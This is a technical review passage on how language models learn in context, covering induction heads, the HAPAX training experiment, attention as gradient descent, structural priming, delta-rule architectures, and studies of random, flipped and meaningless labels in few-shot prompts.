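Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers at many stages of training. To find induction heads, they gave the models a sequence of random tokens followed by a copy of it. A model cannot have memorised such a sequence, so it can predict the copy only by using the original.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning as the average loss on the 500th token minus the average loss on the 50th, so a more negative score means that the model gains more from the text in between. In models with at least two layers, the gain was below 0.22 bits until training had covered about 2.5 billion tokens. It reached about 0.58 bits by 5 billion tokens and stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same period, and a visible bump appeared in the training loss. For the large models, this was only 1–2% of the way through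 training. One-layer transformers developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning, as expected if an induction head needs the output of a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

The score was about the same in models of very different sizes, whereas the gain from examples in the GPT-3 experiments often grew with model size. Models with the same score can therefore differ greatly in few-shot ability. A model can also change during training while its score stays constant. Olsson and colleagues point out that a model gets better at predicting the 50th token as training goes on, so it may need additional mechanisms to achieve the same further reduction in loss.

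Two changes that occur together may have a common cause. For example, the models may have just learned to combine the work of different layers, which would allow many mechanisms besides induction heads. The researchers therefore changed the architecture so that a single layer could match the previous token. Attention compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and the change let each head mix a position's key with the key of the position before it. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and larger models developed it earlier than usual.

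They also switched off attention heads one at a time in the small models. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning, as the score measures it, came from induction heads. They did not do this in the full-scale models, of up to 13 billion weights, for which they had only about 15 snapshots of training each. Their own ratings of the evidence reflect these limits:

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
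|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads produce some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads produce most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The claim about most in-context learning in large models is the most relevant one for GPT-3, but the evidence for it is indirect. That evidence comes partly from a few attention heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that copied random sequences but also did something more abstract. One of them matched words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another worked on lines such as "July bird: 0" and "gray strawberry: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At each colon, about 65% of this head's attention went to earlier lines of the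 same category, which had the correct number. A head like this can solve a few-shot classification task by copying the label of a similar example, without changing an internal predictor.

### Training without a reward for copying

If few-shot learning depends on copying, a model with no incentive to copy should be bad at both. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by changing the loss but not the text. They call the method HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, a linguist's term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

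HAPAX leaves a token out of the loss if it has already followed the same previous token earlier in the window. In "Mira Voss laughed. Mira Voss left.", the second "Voss" is left out because an induction head could predict it. The second "Mira" still counts because "Mira" had not followed a full stop before. The model still reads every token, so it sees the same answers after its predictions as in ordinary training, and only the incentive differs.

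The researchers trained two models from scratch, each with a billion weights, one with HAPAX and one with the ordinary loss. Both trained on 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection. HAPAX ignored the loss on 13.2 billion of those tokens, or 31.7%, which shows how much of ordinary text an induction head could help to predict.

The HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's at the end of training. Only one of its 128 attention heads ever strongly showed the attention pattern of an induction head, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. The smaller number of scored tokens does not explain the lower accuracy, because a third model, trained with the same number of tokens left unscored at random, repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy after 5,000 training steps. At that point, accuracy was 93.7% for the ordinary model and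 13.3% for the HAPAX model.

Copying suffered partly because HAPAX penalises it as well as no longer rewarding it. A token counts in the loss only if it has not followed the previous token earlier in the context window, so predicting a repeat of an earlier continuation is always wrong at those positions. Consistent with this, six of the ten heads with the strongest induction-like attention in the HAPAX model lowered the probability of the token they attended to.

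The researchers then tested few-shot tasks whose answers a model has to produce from its own knowledge, such as giving a country's capital. Each prompt had five examples. These are the average accuracies in per cent, first with ordinary prompts and then with prompts in which no example had the same answer as the question:

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Ordinary model | HAPAX model | Ordinary model, answer left out | HAPAX model, answer left out |
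|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters (capitalisation, word length) | 8 | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings | 4 | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| World knowledge | 11 | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation of single words | 8 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classification of passages | 3 | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All | 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

With ordinary prompts, the two models' averages differ by about one point, but their scores on individual tasks differ widely. The HAPAX model was much better at putting verbs into the past tense (78.2% against 55.3%) and naming capitals (42.3% against 29.6%), but much worse at judging whether a text is positive or negative (17.4% against 64.6%). Classification tasks have few labels, so the right one usually appears among the examples, and a model that copies labels has an advantage.

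The HAPAX model's lead when the answer is left out of the examples can't show that it is the better learner. If a task has only two labels, leaving out the right one means that all five examples show the wrong one. A model that learns from those labels will probably fail, and the ordinary model's score on judging sentiment did fall to 2.7%. The test does show how much the ordinary model relies on labels in its context.

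More examples improved both models on most of these tasks, so the HAPAX model did use its context. However, a list of five other countries and their capitals doesn't include the capital of Egypt, so a billion-weight model that answers "Cairo" must have learned that fact in training. The HAPAX model therefore mainly kept its ability to recognize the task. It usually did much worse than the ordinary model when the answer had to come from the prompt itself, as in tests that required picking an item from a list. It chose the first of three words correctly 19.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model.

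Different parts of the loss thus appear to reward different abilities. The third of tokens that repeat earlier pairs provides most of the incentive to copy, while the other two thirds are enough to train a model to identify many tasks from examples. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that few-shot accuracy fell even when they left exact repetitions intact and broke only looser parallels. A more aggressive version of HAPAX also excluded tokens that resembled a possible copy, which removed 52.5% of the tokens from the loss. The average few-shot score with ordinary prompts fell to 10.9%, which suggests that the looser parallels matter here too.

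Şahin and colleagues also re-examined the abrupt improvement reported in 2022. They recalculated the difference between the 50th and 500th tokens using only texts in which copying could predict neither token. The ordinary model then showed no sudden improvement, and its score did not differ significantly from the HAPAX model's. The original score therefore mostly measures copying, and a jump in it is a poor sign of when a model learns other few-shot tasks.

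Both models also developed function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate. Switching off these heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than switching off the heads with the strongest induction-like attention. Function-vector heads work more like inference about the source than induction heads do, because the examples identify the task and the weights then supply the answer.

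The size of these effects is uncertain. The main comparison used one training run per method, although two further pairs of runs and a pair of models with 2.8 billion weights gave similar results. All the models were small, and their accuracy on some tasks was close to zero, so a loss of ability on those tasks would be hard to detect.

### How attention can carry out a gradient step

A transformer can also correct an internal predictor without changing its own weights. In the simplest case, this predictor multiplies its input $x$ by a number $w$. Suppose the context contains two solved problems, with inputs 1 and 2 and answers 3 and 6, so the correct $w$ is 3. The new input is 4, and the predictor starts from $w = 0$.

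The squared error on the solved problems is $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i (y_i - w x_i)^2$. Gradient descent lowers it by changing $w$ in proportion to each error times its input:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta \sum_i (y_i - w x_i)\, x_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, here 0.1. Since $w$ starts at 0, the errors are just the answers, 3 and 6. The step gives $w = 0.1 \times (3 \times 1 + 6 \times 2) = 1.5$, and the prediction for an input of 4 becomes 6.

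Attention can arrive at the same prediction without ever calculating $w$. In linear attention, a simplified form, a head multiplies the query $q$ by each key $k_i$ to get a weight, and adds up the values $v_i$ with those weights. If the query is the new input, the keys are the old inputs and the values are the old answers, the output is

$$\eta \sum_i v_i\, (k_i \cdot q) = 0.1 \times (3 \times 1 \times 4 + 6 \times 2 \times 4) = 6.$$

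The next layer can take a second step if the current layer has also replaced each answer with the error that remains.

| After layer | Implied $w$ | Error on the first problem | Error on the second problem | Prediction for an input of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 9 |
| 3 | 2.625 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 10.5 |

The correct prediction is 12, and each layer halves the remaining error. The first layer only adds up old answers, giving more weight to those whose inputs have a larger product with the new input, so it could equally count as a loose form of copying. From the second layer on, the calculation uses the difference between an answer and the current prediction, which is a full error signal.

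The example assumes that each input is already paired with its answer. In a stream of tokens, the answer comes one step later, so an earlier layer has to join the two, as a previous-token head does. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald et al., 2023) found this arrangement in small transformers trained by next-token prediction. In each training sequence, the next item was a hidden linear function of the current one, plus noise. The function stayed fixed within a sequence but changed from one sequence to the next. The early layers joined neighbouring items, and the later layers behaved like steps of an optimisation algorithm on the resulting pairs, although training rewarded only accurate predictions of the next item.

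Shen and colleagues (2023) doubt that this tells us much about real language models. In *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024) summarise their objection that many demonstrations of gradient descent in transformers rely on a training objective that directly rewards in-context learning, whereas language models train on natural text. Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning with gradient descent in real models and found that the two behaved inconsistently with each other. The objection about the training objective does not apply to the experiment by von Oswald and colleagues, which used next-token prediction, but the objection about data still does, because every sequence was a linear regression problem.

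### Less expected examples

Zhou and colleagues looked for signs of an error signal in ordinary language models, with ordinary sentences. They used structural priming, people's tendency to reuse a sentence structure they have just come across. English often allows two structures for the same event, as in "A girl bought a guy a coffee" (double object) and "A girl bought a coffee for a guy" (prepositional). How often each structure occurs depends on the verb. "Give", for example, occurs more often with a double object.

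In people, a less expected structure causes more priming, which is called the inverse frequency effect. "The doctor gave a book to the judge" encourages further prepositional sentences more than "The doctor gave the judge a book" encourages further double objects, because "give" usually takes a double object. Psychologists explain this by a learning process that makes larger changes after larger prediction errors. If an earlier sentence only left its structure active in memory, by the same amount each time, the verb's usual structure would make no difference.

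The researchers gave models one sentence, the prime, followed by a target sentence on a different subject with a different verb. They used 22 verbs and 92,400 pairs of sentences. For each prime verb, they calculated the share of probability the model gave to the prepositional version of the target, then fitted a line relating this share to the prime verb's own preference for prepositional sentences.

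If an error signal drives priming, the share of prepositional targets should fall as the prime's verb more strongly favours prepositional sentences, whichever kind of prime is used. When the verb favours prepositional sentences, a double-object prime is surprising and pushes the target strongly towards a double object. A prepositional prime is expected, so it pushes the target only weakly towards another prepositional sentence.

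These are the slopes, with 95% confidence intervals, for sentences in which the recipient was a pronoun:

| Model | After a prepositional prime | After a double-object prime |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.011 (−0.043 to 0.065) | −0.037 (−0.090 to 0.015) |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | −0.020 (−0.067 to 0.026) | −0.086 (−0.126 to −0.045) |
| Llama 2, 13 billion weights | −0.059 (−0.113 to −0.005) | −0.099 (−0.134 to −0.063) |
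| GPT-3 | −0.078 (−0.121 to −0.035) | −0.078 (−0.114 to −0.043) |

All the models showed ordinary priming, but they differed on the inverse frequency effect, in which more surprising primes have a stronger influence. GPT-2 showed no reliable effect at any of three sizes, Llama 2 showed it clearly only after some primes, and GPT-3 showed it after both kinds. In GPT-3, surprise had a smaller effect than structure. Changing the structure of the prime moved the prepositional share by 18 percentage points, while going from a verb that never favours the prepositional structure to one that always does would move it by about 8.

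As a check, the researchers also fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on one prime at a time, so that actual gradient descent changed its weights. Both slopes were negative, but only the slope for double-object primes was reliably below zero. The test can evidently miss an error signal that is present, so GPT-2's flat lines are weak evidence that it has no such signal.

When nouns replaced pronouns, every confidence interval included zero. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models had less practice with such sentences, because pronouns are more common as recipients in web text. However, most slopes were no smaller than before, but their estimates were much less certain. GPT-3 strongly preferred prepositional sentences when the recipient was a noun, and a narrower range of verb preferences would make any slope harder to estimate. A separate study, *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural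 Priming Effects?* (2024), also found an inverse frequency effect linked to verbs in modern language models.

The effect is better supported than the inference from it to an error signal. That inference relies on a premise Zhou and colleagues take from psychology, that only error-driven learning can produce the effect, but belief updating also responds more to surprises. By Bayes' rule, a revealed token $x$ multiplies the weight of a source $s$ by $p(x \mid s)/p(x)$, which is at most $1/p(x)$. If the model gave the token a probability of 0.9, a source's weight can increase by at most 11%, but at a probability of 0.1 it can increase tenfold. The results therefore count against copying that ignores expectations, but they fit both a model that corrects an internal predictor and one that updates its beliefs about the writer's style.

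### Looking for the error inside the model

In a follow-up, *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) gave the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 a sequence of several sentences with the same verb and structure, and recorded its internal state at the verb of the last sentence. They averaged this state over ten such sequences to get a steering vector, a list of numbers that they could add to the model's internal state while it processed a target sentence with no prime before it.

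From the 15th of the model's 40 layers onwards, the steering vectors produced ordinary priming. Vectors from prepositional sentences made prepositional targets more likely, and vectors from double-object sentences made them less likely. But the inverse frequency effect did not appear. The more a prime verb favoured the prepositional structure, the more likely its vector made prepositional targets, which is the opposite of what error correction predicts.

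The vectors nevertheless contained the information needed for an error signal. The researchers defined the error as the verb's preference for the prepositional structure, minus 1 if the prime was prepositional or minus 0 if it was a double object. A verb with a preference of 0.3 therefore has an error of −0.7 after a prepositional prime and 0.3 after a double object. They found a direction in the vectors that tracked this error, and moving the vectors along it shifted the target preferences by graded amounts, as expected under error correction. The unedited vectors did not have this effect.

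This illustrates the difference between information present in a network and information the network uses. It doesn't rule out an error signal elsewhere. The researchers took their vectors only at the verb, before the rest of the sentence reveals its structure, and the signal might arise later. The error they defined also depends heavily on the structure of the prime, so part of what they moved may have been the structure alone. They suggest that error correction may work through a temporary change in how the model calculates, which adding one fixed vector cannot reproduce.

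### Networks with error correction built in

Some architectures make such changes explicitly, so nobody has to infer them from behaviour. They keep a matrix $W$ that links keys to values, both of which the network calculates from its input, and they change it as each token arrives. The simplest version adds every new link to the old ones. The delta rule first checks what $W$ already predicts for the key:

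$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \beta\,(v - Wk)\,k^{\mathsf T},$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the correction. This is one gradient step on the squared error $\frac{1}{2}\lVert v - Wk \rVert^2$. Suppose that $k$ is the number 1 and $W$ currently returns 2. If the new value is 5, simple addition makes the stored value 7, whereas the delta rule with $\beta = 1$ makes it 5. If the new value is 2 again, addition makes it 4 and the delta rule changes nothing, because there was no error.

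Irie and colleagues used this rule in their self-modifying networks, which learned from delayed image labels. Developers have since applied it to language models. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh added a mechanism for forgetting old links in *Gated Delta Networks* (2025), and reported better language modelling and retrieval from context than with the delta rule alone or Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba. Moonshot AI reported in *Kimi Linear* (2025) that a model combining such layers with ordinary attention outperformed one that used only ordinary attention, when both were trained the same way.

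The error in these layers, however, is a mismatch between an internal key and an internal value. It need not agree with the model's error on the next token, since training decides what the keys and values represent. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon and colleagues, 2025) uses the next-token error itself. Its model continues to adjust some of its weights by gradient descent on the text it is reading, much as in dynamic evaluation. Here, though, metalearning has prepared the starting weights for these adjustments, so the outer training directly rewards a model for learning well from each revealed token. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) generalises the idea by treating a network as a set of learning processes that update at different speeds. The paper, from Google, reports lower language-modelling loss than comparable transformers and recurrent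 networks.

Tandon and colleagues tested models with three billion weights that, judging by their loss, used longer contexts as well as transformers with full attention and ran 2.7 times as fast on 128,000 tokens. But full attention was far better at finding a particular item hidden in a long text. Gradient steps compress what a model has read into a fixed number of weights, while attention keeps every token available to copy.

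## From adapting within a document to learning from a few-shot prompt

The argument from delayed feedback also depends on the transfer premise, because few of the documents a language model trains on resemble a few-shot prompt. Researchers disagree about how far the ability to adapt within a document transfers to such prompts, and about whether a model that does well on them has learned the task from the examples or only recognized one it already knew.

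### A broad definition of in-context learning

Transfer would be easy to explain if adapting to a document and learning from a prompt were one ability. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, argue for something close to this. They count any use of context that lowers the loss on later predictions as in-context learning, provided that training on many sequences produced it. To make this precise, they compare the best predictor that has every observation so far, $o_1, \dots, o_t$, with the best one that has only the current observation $o_t$ and its position $t$. Data can produce in-context learning if the context lowers the expected loss $\mathcal{L}$:

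$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\pi^*(o_1, \dots, o_t))] < \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\pi^*(o_t, t))],$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best predictor for the information it has. (The paper prints the inequality the other way round, which must be a slip, because a lower loss is better.) Reciting a fixed sequence does not qualify, since the position alone is enough to predict each item.

Few-shot learning is then a special case of adapting within a document, in which the examples share one relation between input and output. A simpler case is grammatical agreement. In "Boys who Fred chases feed cats", the verb "feed" must be plural because of "Boys", four words earlier. A harder case is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", where a model must work out that "it" is the trophy. Lampinen and colleagues compare this to a few-shot task, because the sentence links two objects to two properties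 and the model must apply those links to a question.

The argument for one broad ability is that such examples differ only slightly from one to the next. If a text defines an invented word and a model uses the definition to answer questions, most people would call that learning. Using what a story has said about a new character to predict a later sentence is not very different. A model may also use the same mechanisms for several purposes. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a model could develop copying heads by predicting simple repetitions and later use them for harder tasks. The experiment by Chen and colleagues is consistent with this, since breaking parallel phrases in web text made few-shot learning worse.

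However, the definition does not show that one kind of in-context learning transfers to another. A model that only makes verbs agree with their subjects already counts as an in-context learner, but it may not be able to learn a rule from five examples. Riechers and colleagues' theorem does not show transfer either, because it covers only contexts like those in the training data. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may seem to make the term "in-context learning" vacuous, and that training on such data does not guarantee learning that generalises. An n-gram model, which predicts each word from the last few words alone, adapts to its context in their sense but will never learn a task from a prompt. Lampinen and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Davidson and colleagues, which found that the function-vector heads for tasks described in instructions are mostly different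 from those for tasks shown by examples, with some overlap. The two kinds of task therefore share only part of their machinery, and experiments are needed to find out whether a particular ability transfers.

### Examples as evidence about a known task

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes an account that requires much less of the model. In this account, the model has already learned the task in training and uses the examples only to identify which task the user wants. This process, task recognition, uses the averaging formula from the discussion of the training loss. The sources are now tasks, which Xie and colleagues call concepts, and each example changes their probabilities.

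One of their prompts reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". Suppose that a model knows two patterns for text of this kind. In one, "was" leads to a nationality, and the person's actual nationality has a probability of 60%. In the other, "was" usually leads to something else, such as an occupation, and the nationality has a probability of only 5%. Before any examples, the model gives the nationality pattern a probability of 10%. (These numbers are invented.)

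"German" is 12 times as probable under the nationality pattern as under the other, so the first example changes the odds from 1:9 to 12:9. The second example multiplies the odds by 12 again, to 144:9.

| Examples in the prompt | Probability of the nationality pattern | Probability of "Polish" after "Marie Curie was" | Loss on "Polish" in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10.5% | 3.25 |
| 1 | 57% | 36% | 1.46 |
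| 2 | 94% | 57% | 0.82 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 60% | 0.74 |

The examples contain no information about Marie Curie. The model had stored her nationality in its weights, and the prompt only made that knowledge relevant.

This calculation ignores how unnatural the prompt is. A biography that gives Einstein's nationality normally continues with his work, not with Gandhi. If the jump to Gandhi is equally unlikely under both patterns, it has no effect on the odds. But if it is four times less likely under the nationality pattern, each further example multiplies the odds by 3 instead of 12. If it is twenty times less likely, further examples count against the correct pattern. Xie and colleagues prove that, as the number of examples grows, a model that has fitted its training data perfectly makes the best possible predictions, provided that the evidence within each example outweighs any evidence the jumps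 give against the correct pattern. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence per jump, and some of that evidence comes from the inputs as well as the answers.

Their proof assumes that the task in the prompt is among those behind the training data. To see what happens when it is not, Xie and colleagues trained small transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 artificial documents, about 10 million tokens, from five hidden Markov models, each representing one concept. Both kinds of network became more accurate when the prompt contained more examples or longer ones. Transformers trained on a single concept or on text with random transitions did not improve with more examples. In-context learning also failed on prompts from five new concepts.

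That failure is weaker evidence than it looks, because five concepts is a very small training pool. The transformers trained by Raventós and colleagues also did badly on new tasks until their training pool was far larger. Still, the experiment with five concepts shows that recognition alone can make accuracy rise with the number of examples, so this familiar few-shot pattern doesn't prove that a model has learned anything new.

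### Examples with random labels

If examples only identify a task, then incorrect answers should do little harm, as long as they are the right kind of answer. "Albert Einstein was Indian" is false, but it still suggests that the list is about nationalities. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. The researchers used six language models, from 774 million weights up to GPT-3, and two methods of getting predictions from each. Prompts normally held 16 examples. In one version, the researchers replaced every answer with one drawn at random from the possible answers.

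Random answers lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all the models, with an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Prompts with random answers still did much better than prompts with no examples. Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated text collection lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most of the setups tested. When the models predicted labels in the usual way, replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points more than random labels of the right kind did. Prompts whose examples did not pair inputs with labels did about as badly as prompts with no examples, or worse.

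On a question with two possible answers, about half of random labels are correct by chance. Random labels therefore contain no information about the rule, but they don't teach an opposite rule either. Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. With these prompts, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of its gain from examples on multiple-choice questions but lost nearly 10 points on classification. Some individual datasets also differed from the averages. On a dataset of financial news, for example, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by almost 14 points. The researchers could afford to test GPT-3 on only six of the datasets.

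They conclude that whether the models learned depends on the definition of learning. If learning means acquiring the relation between inputs and labels from the examples, their results suggest that the models did not learn new tasks. If it includes adjusting to the kind of input, the set of labels and the format, the models did learn.

One of their results, for a model called MetaICL, bears directly on Irie and Lake's argument. MetaICL is a GPT-2 model trained further by metalearning, on many labelled datasets presented as examples followed by a query. Giving it examples with random labels lowered its performance by less than 1 point. A model with an explicit incentive to learn from examples thus made even less use of the labels than ordinary language models did. Min and colleagues suspect that this training encouraged it to rely on whatever was easiest to use, such as the format. Unlike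 the shuffled labels of Santoro and colleagues, labels such as "positive" and "negative" keep their meanings from one dataset to the next, so a model can lower its loss without learning those meanings from the examples.

### Flipped labels and meaningless labels

Random labels cannot reveal whether a model is able to learn a new mapping, because they contain no mapping. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, used two kinds of labels that do. Flipped labels swap the usual ones, so that the examples call good film reviews "negative". Meaningless labels replace them with words such as "foo" and "bar". If accuracy always means agreement with the true answer (or with its assigned meaningless label), the possibilities are as follows:

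| Labels in the examples | A model that only recognises the task | A model that learns the mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accurate | Accurate |
| Flipped | Still accurate | Below chance, because it follows the swap |
| Meaningless | At chance | Accurate |

The researchers used seven classification tasks and normally gave 16 examples of each class. They flipped labels only in the six tasks that had two labels. When every label was flipped, the accuracy of small models stayed fairly flat and often did not fall below chance. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model of undisclosed size, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Swapping every answer would have lowered it to 9.7%, so the model followed the flipped examples most of the time. The original GPT-3 fell only to about chance, because it stopped applying the usual meanings of the labels but did not adopt the new ones.

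The best evidence that size matters comes from Google's PaLM models, which had the same training data and differed only in size. PaLM's accuracy with flipped labels fell as low as 31%. With meaningless labels, the models with 8 and 62 billion weights performed at chance when judging whether one sentence follows from another, while the model with 540 billion did well above chance. The 2022 conclusion that labels matter little was roughly right for the smaller models but not for the larger ones.

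*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that labels matter in smaller models too, as flipping them usually made LLaMA and Falcon models perform significantly worse. A drop in accuracy is weaker evidence that a model has learned the flipped labels than a score below chance, because confusing examples can lower accuracy without teaching the model a new mapping. In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2023) found in a theoretical analysis that larger models are more easily distracted by noise. Following flipped labels more readily may therefore have a drawback, since a model that gives more weight to its examples also gives more weight to mistakes in them.

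These results are harder to apply to the models most people now use, which have had further training on instructions. Lu and colleagues compared PaLM with versions that had received such training. With meaningless labels, the smallest instruction-trained version scored 9.6 points higher than the original. But with flipped labels, none of the instruction-trained versions fell below chance. The training had improved their ability to learn new labels while making them rely even more on the meanings of familiar ones. Instruction training does not always have this second effect, since text-davinci-002 had also received it and did follow flipped labels.

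Researchers can change this balance by changing what training rewards. Google Research's *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* describes training the same PaLM versions further, with an emphasis on the mapping between inputs and labels. The models then performed better on unfamiliar tasks and followed flipped labels much more often. This supports Irie and Lake's general view that networks acquire an ability when training rewards it. It also suggests that next-token prediction and training on instructions had left much of the models' ability to follow such mappings undeveloped.

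### Measuring recognition and learning separately

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, give the two abilities precise definitions. Task recognition uses the inputs $x_i$ and the labels $y_i$ but not which label belongs to which input. For a model that only recognises tasks,

$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}).$$

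Shuffling the labels among the examples would make no difference to a model that only uses them to recognize a task it already knows. In task learning, the model uses the example pairs to acquire a mapping it did not have before.

Pan and colleagues measured recognition by using random labels with a normal prompt. They measured learning by replacing the labels with numbers, letters or symbols and removing all wording that described the task. They changed which number stood for which class in every prompt, because language models tend to associate even "0" with "negative". They compared the results with those from ordinary prompts on 16 classification datasets, using GPT-3, LLaMA and Meta's OPT models.

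Recognition barely changed with the size of the model or the number of examples. With eight examples, the smallest GPT-3 model was already about 10 points better than guessing. Learning improved with both. When the labels were numbers, small models gained almost nothing from more examples, but the largest GPT-3 and OPT models, given 16 examples, were as accurate as with ordinary labels. The trend was weaker for harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

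GPT-3 could therefore learn that "0" means "positive" but, in the experiment by Lu and colleagues, not that "negative" means "positive". This difference is plausible because number labels conflict with little in the weights, whereas a flipped label has to overcome a strong association. A model that fails with flipped labels may still be able to learn new mappings.

The two abilities can compete during training. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tracked both in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* and found that the stronger the competition, the worse the models did at in-context learning overall. Singh and colleagues' experiments also showed competition, but between the weights and the context, whereas both abilities here use the context.

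Pan and colleagues concede that their test of learning might measure an advanced form of recognition, in which a model maps the examples onto something it has already learned. Suppose a model has recognised that the examples sort film reviews by sentiment, and only has to work out which number stands for which sentiment. With two classes there are two possible assignments, so the examples have to supply only 1 bit of information. With six classes there are 720 assignments, or about 9.5 bits. The model must first discover that sentiment is the relevant difference, since the prompt no longer includes that information. Even so, these tests require far less new information than learning an unfamiliar skill.

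In *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023), Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 pairs of numbers from a straight line with a random slope and intercept, without telling it that the relation was linear. The model initially predicted increasing functions with positive values, so the researchers used lines that mostly sloped downwards and had negative values. Its predictions improved with each pair of numbers and were about as good as those of a standard statistical method that assumes a straight line. They improved further as the prompt went through up to five different lines in turn. After two lines, the model predicted that the next one would slope downwards.

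This second kind of improvement shows a model learning from its context alone what sort of task to expect. It was uncommon in 2023. The smaller GPT-3 models did not show it, nor did Llama 2 or Falcon, but the open model MPT-30B did.

The result is hard to call pure recognition, because no training text could list every slope and intercept. But the training data must have included many straight lines, so the model could have learned their general form there and used the examples only to estimate the slope and intercept. The same ambiguity arose with the networks of 2001. Recognition and learning are therefore better seen as two ends of a scale, which measures how much of the information comes from the weights and how much has to come from the examples.

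### Prompts with many examples

Early models could fit only a few dozen examples into their context, while later ones can fit hundreds or thousands. By Bayes' rule, this should help most with unexpected tasks. Suppose a model initially assigns flipped labels a millionth of the probability of normal ones, and each example is three times as probable if the labels are flipped. After 13 examples, the odds have shifted by a factor of $3^{13}$, or about 1.6 million, so flipped labels are now more likely than normal ones. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of how unlikely the task was at first, though no number is enough if the model gives the task zero probability.

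Real models use additional examples less efficiently than this ideal predictor, and how much they gain depends on what there is to learn from the examples. Min and colleagues found little improvement beyond eight examples, whether the labels were correct or random, as one would expect if the models had recognised the task by then. Pan and colleagues found that the largest models continued to improve up to 32 examples when they had to learn new labels. Evo2, the DNA model, was still improving at 128 examples when the examples illustrated rules for transforming strings.

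But improvement from a long prompt is not by itself evidence of task learning. Lampinen and colleagues discuss work by Agarwal and colleagues (2024) on many-shot prompts, which contain many examples. In one experiment, the prompt contained only problems, without solutions, and the model's performance still improved substantially. The problems can't have taught the model a mapping, because they included no answers. They may have indicated which skills to use, which would again be recognition. The model should need answers only when the task is truly new.

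*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) develops the Bayesian account further for larger models, extending it from artificial problems to practical settings. It also applies the account to activation steering, in which researchers alter a model's internal state directly, as Zhou and colleagues did with their steering vectors.

### How similar the tasks have to be

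Both recognition and learning depend on how the new task relates to the tasks in training. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives this dependence exactly for a simple case. A task is a list of $d$ hidden numbers, as in the experiment by Raventós and colleagues, and a simplified linear attention layer predicts the answer to a new question from solved examples. The matrix $C_{\text{train}}$ describes how much each hidden number, and each combination of them, varies between the training tasks, and $C_{\text{test}}$ does the same for the test tasks.

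The prediction error turns out to be a sum of two parts. One does not depend on how the directions of variation in training and testing line up. The other measures their misalignment, and in its simplest form would be

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(C_{\text{test}}\, C_{\text{train}}^{-1}\right).$$

For example, suppose a task consists of two numbers that vary independently, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2 in training. If the test tasks vary in the same way, the measure is 1. If only one number varies in the test, with a variance of 2, the measure is 0.56 when it is the first number and 5 when it is the second. A model trained mostly on differences in one number is poorly prepared for tasks that differ in the other, even though the total variance is the same. The full formula replaces $C_{\text{train}}^{-1}$ with a matrix that also accounts for the noise, the prompt length and the number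 of training tasks.

According to the theory, increasing the number of different training tasks lowers the error when the test tasks are well aligned with the training tasks, but can raise it when they are poorly aligned. Diversity therefore helped so much in the experiment by Raventós and colleagues partly because the new tasks came from the same range as the training tasks. Similarly, training a language model on more documents of the same kind may not prepare it for a very different prompt.

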